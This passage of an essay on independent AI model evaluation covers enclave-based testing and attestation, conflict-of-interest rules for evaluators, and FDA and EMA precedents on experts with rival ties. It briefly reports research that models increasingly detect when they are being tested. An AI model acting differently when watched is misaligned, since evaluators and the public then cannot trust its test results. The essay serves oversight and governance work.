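Enclaves have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclave hardware, including one from 2025. The software around the chips can fail too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes 28 problems in a service that runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. Eight of them might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed them, but finding such problems takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing a similar service at Google, which is more than most evaluators could take on.

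The builders of these systems reply that an attestation also shows which version of the chip's software is running, so users can refuse a version with a known flaw. That doesn't help with a flaw nobody has reported. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' chips. An attacker would then have to break all of them to fake the result, but only one to steal the weights. A developer may prefer to keep the enclave in its own guarded building, which protects the weights but gives its staff physical access to the machine that holds the evaluator's questions. A site guarded jointly by the developer and the evaluator would be fairer to both.

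A second problem is that a fixed test suits only some evaluations. Evaluators often learn most by reading what a model did and then trying something they hadn't planned. The AI Security Institute has built a tool, Transect, to help them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Apollo Research (2026) says that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that evaluators need access to the models' internals to account for this. If approving each new idea took as long as approving the computation did in the 2024 trial, 20 ideas would take about nine hours of meetings.

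Enclaves can be more flexible than that. The two sides decide what leaves the enclave, and AVERI's staff could decrypt and read Gemini's answers. If the developer approves a program that accepts any prompt, the evaluator can change the prompts freely and needs approval only for new code. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an AI system could read and summarize material too sensitive to release. The evaluator couldn't check the summary, which makes it a poor substitute for a transcript when a single odd line may be the most important finding. Enclaves are even less suited to the work METR and others do inside companies, because that work includes interviewing staff, which a program can't do.

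The tested model may also differ from the one customers get, a problem that attestation can partly solve. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes the fingerprints of the model and the test together with the score. Customers later use the model in another enclave, which starts only if the weights have the same fingerprint, so a developer could not pass the test with one model and sell another.

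But few developers serve their models this way, and developers change their models often. Even a harmless change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, while a new filter or set of instructions can alter a product's behaviour without changing the weights. Small technical changes can also affect performance. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of one benchmark's questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change.

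Finally, an attestation shows that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was good. An evaluator who wants to help A can choose easy questions, and an enclave makes this harder to spot because nobody else sees the questions. Schnabl and colleagues say the auditor should first agree on the questions and grading code with a regulator, who can judge whether the test is hard enough. In Google's trial, MLCommons supplied AVERI with prompts and AVERI judged the answers, so neither controlled the whole test.

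Enclaves could make Karl's kind of bias easier to catch. If an enclave had recorded every run in a log that neither he nor A could edit, the log would have included the score he rejected, the extra attempts and the better tools. A reader could have compared it with the log for B's model and asked why he stopped testing that model after one run. But if Karl had decided before the first run to give A's model more attempts than B's, each log would have shown him following his plan.

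## Disclosure, recusal and exclusion of evaluators with ties

Logs would not reveal Karl's bias if he had planned it in advance, but his employer could have avoided the problem by asking what shares he owned before giving him the work.

### What each remedy can fix

Disclosure means telling other people about a tie. Its effect depends on whom Karl tells and when. If he tells his employer before he starts, the employer can give the job to a colleague. If he tells only the readers of his published report, they learn that the report may be too harsh on A but can't tell by how much.

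Recusal means standing aside from a particular evaluation because of a tie. It prevents bias only if Karl doesn't read A's records or advise the colleague who replaces him. It also fails when the whole organisation has the tie. If Karl's employer got most of its money from B, everyone there would have to stand aside.

Divestment means giving up the interest, usually by selling shares. Karl could then keep working with no financial reason to slant his report, if he sold before he learned anything about A. But divestment can't remove ties such as a former job or a family relationship. Brundage and colleagues point out that former employees of private companies also find it hard to sell their shares at short notice. Many people own small stakes in several developers through index funds, so most rules cover only direct holdings.

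Exclusion means barring everyone with a certain kind of tie, whatever their circumstances. For example, a rule that requires a company's shareholders to recuse themselves excludes them from testing that company's models but leaves them free to test those of other companies. Exclusion is easy to enforce because nobody has to guess how strongly a tie affects a particular person, but it also turns away people whose judgment would have been sound.

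Disclosure, recusal and exclusion would not have stopped Ines. She joined Developer B a year after testing Developer A's model, so as far as anyone knew, she had no tie to disclose when she tested it. These remedies can prevent leaks only by evaluators who already have ties, and only if someone acts before those evaluators see the secrets.

### The rules now in use

AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to a common rule. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND among the other founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Many of the organisations that follow the standard therefore belong to the body that wrote it. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds practices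 of its own.

Under AEF-1, the tested developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, such as staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule on shares: people should stand aside if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman describes the family provision more narrowly, as covering a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant.

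Transluce's conflict-of-interest policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, requires staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation to report potential conflicts. Transluce may then recuse them or have someone check their work more closely. At a minimum, it recuses them from evaluating the systems of any developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, but the policy doesn't define "significant". When Transluce publishes its findings, it also discloses any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. It can therefore test OpenAI's models despite receiving donations from Anthropic employees, but it has to disclose those donations.

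Brundage and colleagues proposed that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, but that others on the team be allowed to hold it if they disclose it. Someone who recently left the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. A lead auditor with no shares could then merely sign what a subcontractor with many shares has written. They acknowledge this possibility and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

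At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report of 21 October, describes independence as freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office may still revise its views. Unlike a ban, a score can penalise a small tie only slightly. But if the scores for skill and independence were added together, an evaluator with excellent technical staff could make up for being too close to the developer.

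| Rule | Ties to the tested developer | Ties to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, control of the evaluator | Barred | Not expressly barred; the evaluator discloses any stake the competitor holds |
| AEF-1, staff | Recusal for direct shares; disclosure of a current job | Disclosure |
| Transluce, staff | Recusal for a job or a significant financial interest | Staff report the tie, and Transluce decides what to do |
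| Transluce, funding | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Brundage and colleagues | No direct shares for lead auditors; disclosure for others | Disclosure |
| EU AI Office's description of independence | Covered | Not mentioned |
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | No ownership or governance of the evaluator | The same |

Most, but not all, of these rules are stricter about ties to the tested developer than about ties to its competitors. Transluce discloses funding from both the tested developer and its immediate competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter asks that "frontier AI companies" not own or govern embedded evaluators, and the plural seems to cover competitors as well as the company where the evaluators are embedded. A minority stake like the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire would probably still be allowed.

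### Whether rival ties deserve milder rules

As far as bias is concerned, there is a good case for the difference. Shares in a competitor usually bias an evaluator less than shares in the company she is testing. The developer can also defend itself against an unduly harsh report, since it knows the model, reads the draft and has a strong reason to point out mistakes. If a report is too lenient, the developer has no reason to object, and outsiders rarely know enough to notice. Leniency can also do more damage. Karl's harshness delayed A by two months, whereas a lenient evaluator might pass a model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers.

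That argument doesn't extend to control of an evaluator. If B controlled the organisation testing A, B could choose the staff, the tests and when to release bad results. This is no less serious than control by A, so it is hard to see why AEF-1 should expressly forbid only one of them.

To prevent leaks, the rules should be stricter about evaluators' ties to competitors than about their ties to the developer whose model is being tested. An evaluator who hopes to work for that developer can't do much harm by telling it its own secrets, but one who hopes to work for a competitor may have something valuable to offer. The existing rules mostly concern independence and leave secrecy to confidentiality agreements and access controls. These measures are weakest against what people remember, so it makes sense to choose carefully who sees confidential information.

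Strict rules against testing models from a developer one has ties to can lead evaluators to test a competitor's models instead. Suppose Karl's employer bars him from testing B's models because he owns shares in B. If the organisation is small, it may well reassign him to test a model from A, which competes with B.

Recusal can be awkward when a report covers several competing developers, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did with four. Tom Cunningham, formerly of OpenAI, worked on the report's evaluations and infrastructure. If METR had recused him from the part about OpenAI, he would have worked only on his former employer's competitors.

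### Raggedy Andy and the gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman illustrates the weaknesses of AEF-1 with a fictional story about two siblings, Raggedy Ann and Raggedy Andy, who start an AI company. Their father, Richard, invests in it. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from Richard's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one and accepts the offer.

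According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. Andy has no shares, and his sister is neither his spouse nor his dependant. He no longer works for the company and hasn't yet started his new job. His funding comes from a charity rather than the company. He could fill in the checklist truthfully and appear independent.

This is a little unfair to AEF-1, which also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and Andy plainly broke that requirement. But a checklist is meant to make people report ties they might overlook or prefer not to mention, and a narrow question can fail to do that. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about employment while a team member was discussing a job with Anthropic.

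All of Andy's ties are to the company he is evaluating. The same gaps would remain if he tested a competitor's model instead, but he would then have reason to be too harsh.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. The medical journal editors' policy takes only about a page, but AEF-1's length is excusable because it covers more than conflicts of interest. His complaint that it neglects other fields is stronger, because some of them have already dealt with the gaps he describes.

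His model for handling ties to rivals is the guideline panels of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. A panellist with a tie to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. This lets the panel use her specialist knowledge, although she may still persuade those who vote.

Copying this rule for AI would reduce bias but could make leaks worse. An evaluator can't usefully discuss developer A's monitoring without learning how it works, and A would be especially reluctant to share that with someone who has ties to its competitor B. For confidential work, it would be better for an evaluator with such ties to contribute before anyone on the team sees A's secrets. She could suggest what to test, or check the team's methods on a model whose weights are public. People without ties would then examine A's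 systems and decide what the results mean.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded to it in his second post. The standard-setters' other statements of their position predate his criticism. The signatories of the forum's open letter ask evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, which assumes that some will remain. They present AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and accept that much more work is needed, so they could probably agree with many of his points without abandoning the approach.

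Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, also prefer managing ties to excluding everyone who has one. They suggest that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, with rotation to address familiarity and cooling-off periods to address future jobs. The cooling-off period could cover jobs at competitors as well as at the developer. They also suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the findings of evaluators who spend a long time inside one company. Such a review might have caught Andy's favourable report if he had been an ordinary employee, but it would have been less likely to help because he ran the organisation and could choose the reviewer.

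Rules for individuals don't easily answer Bak-Coleman's broader objection, made in his first post, that the same people and donors keep reappearing in a small world. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads the standards group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety. Neither career shows that anyone is biased. But if most evaluators share friends, funders and former employers, replacing one of them with a colleague may change little.

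### The argument for excluding everyone with a tie

Someone who takes these criticisms seriously might want to bar evaluators with a tie to any frontier developer. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Ties distort evaluators' judgment.
2. Disclosing a tie does not cure the distortion.
3. There are enough capable experts without ties to do the work.

If all three are true, there is little reason to let people with ties take part.

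Evidence from other fields, including medicine, supports the claim that ties distort judgment. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on how bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even when they mean to be fair. Forensic science developed safeguards for this reason. But nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI evaluation, and it surely differs between someone who owns $500 of a company's shares and someone who is about to join it.

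Excluding evaluators with ties would also leave some biases in place. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' employees know one another and hold similar views about AI's dangers. An evaluator could hold those views without owning shares in a developer or ever having worked for one. Excluding a former employee could also make the evaluation less accurate, even if it made the team less biased, because she may know where the company hides its problems.

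The best-known evidence against disclosure is an experiment reported in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden interest in high guesses suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers discounted advice when they knew about the adviser's interest, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it, so disclosure moved their guesses further in the advisers' favor. Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may exaggerate to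 make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Unlike the students, an evaluator has her name on the report and will want work in future, and the developer can challenge her findings. Disclosure can also discourage people from acquiring conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it.

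The coin experiment also tested disclosure only as a warning to the person receiving the advice. If Karl tells his employer about his shares and it assigns someone else, nobody has to guess how far to discount his report. The experiment is therefore a reason to act on disclosures before the work begins. It counts most against the common practice of letting an evaluator with ties to a rival do the work, then mentioning the tie when the report comes out.

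The main weakness in the argument for excluding evaluators with ties is that there may be too few experts without them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with frontier companies' staff. Brundage and colleagues would let some shareholders take part because many experts hold equity, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

These accounts come largely from people who work in AI evaluation and might lose work under a stricter rule. They are probably right about the present shortage, but it need not be permanent. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to invest in training and certification, and they argue that evaluation teams need interviewers, statisticians and specialists in the places where people use AI. Many of these people have never worked for an AI company. Proficiency tests could show which newcomers are ready.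 Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some of these tests among an evaluator's ordinary cases so that she doesn't know when she is being tested. The same method could help settle whether ties matter, by giving evaluators with and without ties the same model with a planted flaw and comparing their reports.

The argument also depends on how broadly one defines a tie. A narrow definition, covering current employees and large shareholders, leaves plenty of eligible experts but misses most of what worries Bak-Coleman. Adding old jobs, friends and donors' investments catches more possible bias but leaves few people to do the work.

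### A pool of 40 experts

Suppose that 40 people in the world can evaluate a frontier model, and that A and B are the only developers. Ten of them have ties only to A, ten only to B, five to both, and 15 to neither. A is about to release a model.

| Ties | Experts | Eligible if own ties are barred | Eligible if rival ties are barred too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
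| Both | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 15 |

Excluding people with ties to A, the developer whose model is being tested, leaves 25 people, ten of whom have a tie to B, A's only competitor. If an evaluator picks a team of five from them at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one member has a tie to B and a 30% chance that most members do. Excluding people with ties to B as well leaves 15 people, enough for three teams.

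The shortage appears when both companies need testing at once. Suppose A and B release models in the same month and each evaluation takes 12 people. Only 15 experts have no ties, so a ban on all ties leaves nine of the 24 places empty. A ban only on ties to the company being tested allows every place to be filled, but at least nine go to people with a tie to the other company.

The nine people with rival ties would do much less harm in jobs that don't involve seeing confidential records or deciding on the findings. Suppose four people in each team of 12 do that sensitive work, while the other eight write questions and build testing software. Eight of the 15 untied experts can fill the sensitive positions in both teams, and the other seven can join the nine with rival ties in the remaining jobs. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for people with ties to the developer being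 tested, with a stricter rule for whoever leads the work. The arrangement described here also controls who sees the developer's confidential records.

Under this arrangement, someone with shares in B who helps write the questions for A could still pass them to B before B's own test. The members without ties should write some of the questions themselves and keep them private, much as SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks in reserve.

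A pool with enough evaluators overall can still be short of particular skills. Suppose that only eight of the 40 know how to examine a model's internals, and that most of them learned to do it at A or B. Three have ties to A, three to B, one to both and one to neither. Excluding those with ties to A from a test of A's model leaves four specialists. Excluding those with ties to B as well leaves one, who may be busy or ill. It would then be reasonable to let a specialist with a small holding in B take part, provided that she sold it first or worked under close supervision, and that the report explained why she was allowed to take part.

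Each additional competitor shrinks the untied group. If a third developer, C, has ties to five of the 15, a ban on all ties leaves ten people to test A's model. If the ban also covers people who work for organisations whose donors own shares in AI companies, and seven of the ten do, three remain. The milder rule still leaves 25, because it doesn't depend on how many competitors A has.

Training more experts could eventually make the stricter rule practical. In the original example, ten new experts without ties would raise the number without ties from 15 to 25, as many as the milder rule allows now. But A and B would also want to hire the new experts.

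## How drug regulators treat experts who work with a rival company

Drug regulators have long faced the same shortage of independent experts, because people who understand a new drug have often worked for the company that makes it or for one that makes something similar. In 2005, a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart, but no cardiologist took part. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), this was partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. American and European regulators have different rules for experts with company ties, and researchers and courts have examined how well the rules work.

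### Secrets and shareholdings at the FDA

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to show the FDA how it makes the drug and what its trials found, including results it has not published. Two federal laws make it a crime to pass such secrets on. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and loses their job. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also forbids anyone who learns a secret method or process through the FDA's powers from using it to their own advantage. An FDA reviewer who moved to a competitor and, like Ines, used what she remembered to guide its work might break that law without taking any files, though a prosecutor would find this as hard to prove as Developer A would.

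The agency also restricts what its staff own. Employees who have to file financial disclosure reports generally can't hold shares in a company that gets at least a tenth of its sales from products the FDA regulates, and neither can their spouses or minor children. The rule applies whether the company is the applicant or a competitor. Under such a rule, moving Karl to a test of A would not have solved the problem of his shares in B.

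The nearest equivalent in AI would be for evaluators' permanent staff to sell their direct holdings in every frontier developer. There are only about seven such companies, so this would be a small burden for most staff, except former employees of those developers whose shares are hard to sell.

### Waivers for outside advisers

The FDA is more flexible with the outside experts on its advisory committees, who vote on questions such as whether it should approve a drug. Most count as special government employees, so the criminal laws on secrets and conflicts of interest apply to them too. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains how the agency screens them. Before each meeting, members list any investments, contracts, grants and relationships connected with the topic. If the FDA finds a financial conflict, it either recuses the member or grants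 a waiver.

To grant a waiver, the FDA must decide that the member's interest is too small to affect their work, or that its need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. In January 2025, it granted one for a meeting about an injection for leg pain to a committee member who owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

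The agency has to publish the size and nature of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting, so anyone who objects can do so before the vote. If an AI evaluator discloses a tie only in the final report, the tested developer has no chance to object before the testing.

Conflict-of-interest waivers have become uncommon. The FDA sent 496 invitations for 17 meetings of the committees that deal with opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. It recorded 15 recusals and granted one waiver. It also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them look biased, and it doesn't publish those decisions.

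The FDA no longer publishes how it judges financial conflicts. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) describes guidance from 2008 that set out 11 steps for staff to follow and barred waivers for committee members whose family holdings in the affected companies exceeded $50,000. The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2019 to update it, and GAO found in March 2026 that the agency had still not published a replacement.

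### How advisers with ties vote

At a meeting in 2005, a committee reviewed three painkillers of the same type, made by the competitors Merck and Pfizer. According to a count cited by Lurie and colleagues, members who had received consulting fees from at least one maker cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Competition between the makers did little to balance the committee, perhaps because doubts about one drug tend to spread to others of its type.

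Lurie and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Voting advisers disclosed a financial tie in 28% of their appearances. Seventy-six meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The researchers left out unanimous votes, compared how members with and without ties voted at the same meeting, then pooled the results.

Members with ties to a competitor were 1.2 times as likely as others to vote for the drug. For example, if 50% of the others had voted yes, 60% of those with rival ties would have done so. The researchers checked the result with a simulation that gave each member with rival ties the same chance of voting yes as colleagues without ties at the same meeting. Over 100,000 runs, the simulation produced an average of 29.5 yes votes, with 95% of runs between 23.5 and 34.5. The members actually cast 36 yes votes,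 which is above that range.

This was the opposite of the expected result, since a competitor normally gains when the FDA turns a drug down. The FDA argued that its advisers were voting against their own financial interests, and paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to extend the study. Ackerley and colleagues added later meetings, as well as committees on medical devices and biological products, for a total of 172 meetings. They found the same tendency among members with rival ties, but it was statistically significant only in the simulation, where those members cast 95 yes votes against an expected 82.5. The replication was not fully independent, because 74 of the 172 meetings came from the first study.

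Both teams had a stake in the argument. The FDA was paying for a study of its own advisers, while Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. Both teams found much the same pattern, which makes it more believable.

The other main study, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It distinguished members with ties only to the applicant from those with ties to both the applicant and its competitors.

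| Study | Members' ties | Voting for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Applicant | 0.74 times as likely (0.39 to 1.39) |
| Lurie and colleagues | Competitor | 1.20 times as likely (1.12 to 1.28) |
| Ackerley and colleagues | Applicant | 0.85 times as likely (0.66 to 1.10) |
| Ackerley and colleagues | Competitor | 1.13 times as likely (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Pham-Kanter | Applicant only | Odds 1.49 times as high (p = 0.03) |
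| Pham-Kanter | Applicant and competitor | Odds 1.16 times as high (p = 0.48) |
| Pham-Kanter | Advisory board of the applicant only | Odds 4.97 times as high (p = 0.005) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. Differences in likelihood look larger when expressed as odds. If an untied member had a 50% chance of voting yes, odds 1.49 times as high would mean a 60% chance, and odds 4.97 times as high would mean 83%.

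The studies seem to disagree about ties to the applicant, but the first two could not measure their effect well. Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings for that comparison, and both teams counted people with ties to both sides in each group. Pham-Kanter's larger sample suggests that an exclusive tie to the applicant makes an adviser more lenient, especially if the adviser sits on one of the company's boards. Having ties to both sides seems to matter less. Opposing interests might cancel out, as Nadia's shares did, or an expert who works for many companies may depend less on any one of them.

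It is harder to explain why advisers with rival ties favoured the applicant. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with any tie to the industry may tend to view it favourably. If so, an AI evaluator who used to work for B might be lenient towards A because she is used to how the industry does things.

Advisers with ties rarely decided the outcome of a vote. Excluding them would not have reversed any of the results in the first study. In the second, it would have changed seven of 139 outcomes, mostly by creating or breaking a draw. Only one would have changed from a yes to a no, a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of the nasal flu vaccine FluMist outweighed its risks for young children.

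### What the votes can't show

Companies hire knowledgeable people, so committee members with ties to them may vote differently because they are better informed. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the same committees, therefore set out to separate members' skill from their bias. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. They also found that expertise explained more of the voting than conflicts did.

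The FDA had also screened the members before they voted. Those with the worst conflicts had stood aside or never joined, so the studies only show how members voted when the agency considered their ties tolerable. The first two studies treated a small shareholding and a large consulting contract as equivalent, and relied on members to report their own ties. None of the studies could establish which votes were right, so a member with ties who voted for a drug may have been judging it on its merits.

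Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence that members' ties affected their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings, and whose travel is often paid for by the applicant. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour. This may be partly because the FDA doesn't choose those speakers or require them to disclose anything.

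There is some evidence that strict rules have drawbacks. A 2007 law limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, until Congress removed the limit in 2012. Cooper and Golec found that advisory committee members' average expertise fell sharply after the law and that votes for approval rose, which the law's supporters presumably did not want. But Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 committees already kept the share of appearances with a conflict at or below 20%, which suggests that regulators who look hard enough can often find people without ties.

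Even a strict rule on current financial ties does not cover past ones. *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Hayes and Prasad, 2018) cites an analysis of 385 meetings held after the law changed. Few members had active conflicts, but at 27% of the meetings at least one voting member had a past financial tie.

For AI evaluators, the votes are reasonable evidence that close, exclusive ties to the tested company matter. They give little support to the idea that ties to a rival make people harsh. They may also understate the problem, because an FDA adviser votes in public on evidence that others have prepared, while an AI evaluator often decides what evidence to collect. None of these studies looked for leaks, so they can't show whether someone with ties to a rival can be trusted with secrets.

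### Europe's rules on rival products

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Union, and the European Commission makes the final decision. EU law bars the agency's experts from having interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality. They declare their financial interests every year and declare any relevant ones again at each meeting.

The agency's 2016 policy on competing interests, which Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024) sets out, had a definition that AI evaluators could almost copy. A rival product was one that targeted similar patients for the same clinical purpose and could compete commercially with the product under review. The restrictions depended on the expert's role:

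| Expert's current work for a drug company | Place in an expert group |
|---|---|
| General advice, or advice on several medicines | None |
| Advice on one medicine | No part in procedures on the "relevant" medicine |
| Leading a trial of a medicine | May discuss the "relevant" medicine but not join the final deliberations or vote |

The policy didn't define "relevant". The agency took it to mean the medicine the expert worked on, so someone leading a trial of one drug could join the group assessing a competing drug. A separate rule on rival products applied only when there were one or two rivals, and only to people in senior roles, such as committee chairs and members leading an assessment. The agency reasoned that when many medicines compete, no single company gains much from a competitor's failure.

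That is a fair argument about bias, but it does not apply to leaks, because a stolen training method is worth at least as much to B when A has six competitors as when it has one.

### Aplidin and Hopveus

Two companies whose drugs the Commission had refused went to court over the experts. The first, Pharma Mar, had applied to sell Aplidin, a blood cancer treatment. In October 2020, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for Pharma Mar because the assessment had not sufficiently guaranteed impartiality. Some of the experts worked for a university hospital, and the court treated them like employees of a drug company.

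Germany and Estonia appealed, and in June 2023 the Court of Justice set that assessment aside. It held that the lower court had been wrong to equate hospital experts with company employees (IEU Monitoring, 2023). It also held that the agency has broad discretion to balance impartiality against the need for the best scientific advice, as long as its restrictions match the importance of the interests concerned. By the same logic, an AI evaluator employed by a university that has dealings with Google would not count as a Google employee, though the dealings might still matter.

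The second case limited that discretion. D & A Pharma wanted approval for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. After the agency gave a negative opinion in 2019, the company asked it to look again, and the agency consulted a group of outside experts. One of them was leading a late-stage European trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence. A second advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular medicines. The agency gave another negative opinion, the Commission refused to approve the drug in July 2020, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

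It had two main reasons. It did not consider the two drugs rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop. The company also had no evidence that the experts had said or done anything biased.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both. Two products are rivals if patients and doctors could see one as a valid alternative to the other, and the same patient might well use both at different stages of treatment. An applicant doesn't have to prove bias, which it couldn't have done here because the experts' discussions were confidential. The agency has to offer enough guarantees to rule out "any legitimate doubt", and one member with a conflict of interest is enough to create that doubt, even if the group reaches its opinion together and that member has no leading role.

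The court therefore held that the agency could not let someone join the group, even for discussion only, if they were currently advising on a rival product or leading a company-sponsored trial of one. It thought a member could influence colleagues just by speaking. The ruling is stricter than the American cardiologists' rule that Bak-Coleman recommends, under which such a person may speak but not vote.

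It also said that when experts are scarce, the need for good advice can justify relaxing the rules somewhat, but the agency may not use its wish for more experts as an excuse for restrictions too weak to ensure an impartial procedure.

The court annulled the refusal because the agency should have consulted its standing group of psychiatric experts when the company asked. It did not find that AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals or that anyone had been biased. The court left the 2016 policy in place, which D & A Pharma had not challenged, but the agency could no longer interpret "relevant medicine" in a way that let such experts take part. The court did not decide whether it was lawful to limit the separate rule on rival products to cases with one or two rivals.

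According to a commentary published on Lexis+, a legal research service, the ruling was welcome for drug companies but likely to cause difficulties with rare diseases, where qualified experts are few and most inevitably do work for the industry. AI evaluation has a similar shortage of independent experts.

### What carries over to AI

A drug agency can set strict rules for its experts because a company can't sell its drug without the agency's approval, and so can't withdraw its cooperation if it dislikes the choice of expert. Most AI evaluators lack this power. AI companies could leave METR's *Frontier Risk Report* at any time, and OpenAI can veto the staff Transluce sends. A developer has good reason to veto people with ties to its competitors, but little reason to veto people who are likely to be lenient. Private evaluators therefore need to be especially careful about ties to the developer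 being tested, while a drug agency has to do its own screening for ties to both the company and its rivals.

The European agency also had time to stop the work of one expert group and set up another, because more than two years passed between D & A Pharma's application and the Commission's refusal. By contrast, Transluce could hardly start again if it discovered a serious conflict in the fourth week of its six-week assessment. Checking people in advance would help. The European agency keeps a list of accredited experts and collects their declarations every year, and the AI Evaluator Forum could do the same for its members' staff.

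Waivers are also safer at the FDA than they would be in AI testing. The agency's permanent staff, who mostly can't own shares in drug companies, make the final decision, and a committee member with a conflict is only one of a dozen or more members. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, rested on the judgment of a very small team. Settled methods also limit a drug reviewer's discretion, since a company normally fixes the main measure of success before a trial begins. In AI, a waiver makes sense for an outside adviser who comments on a test plan, but much less for someone who runs the tests.

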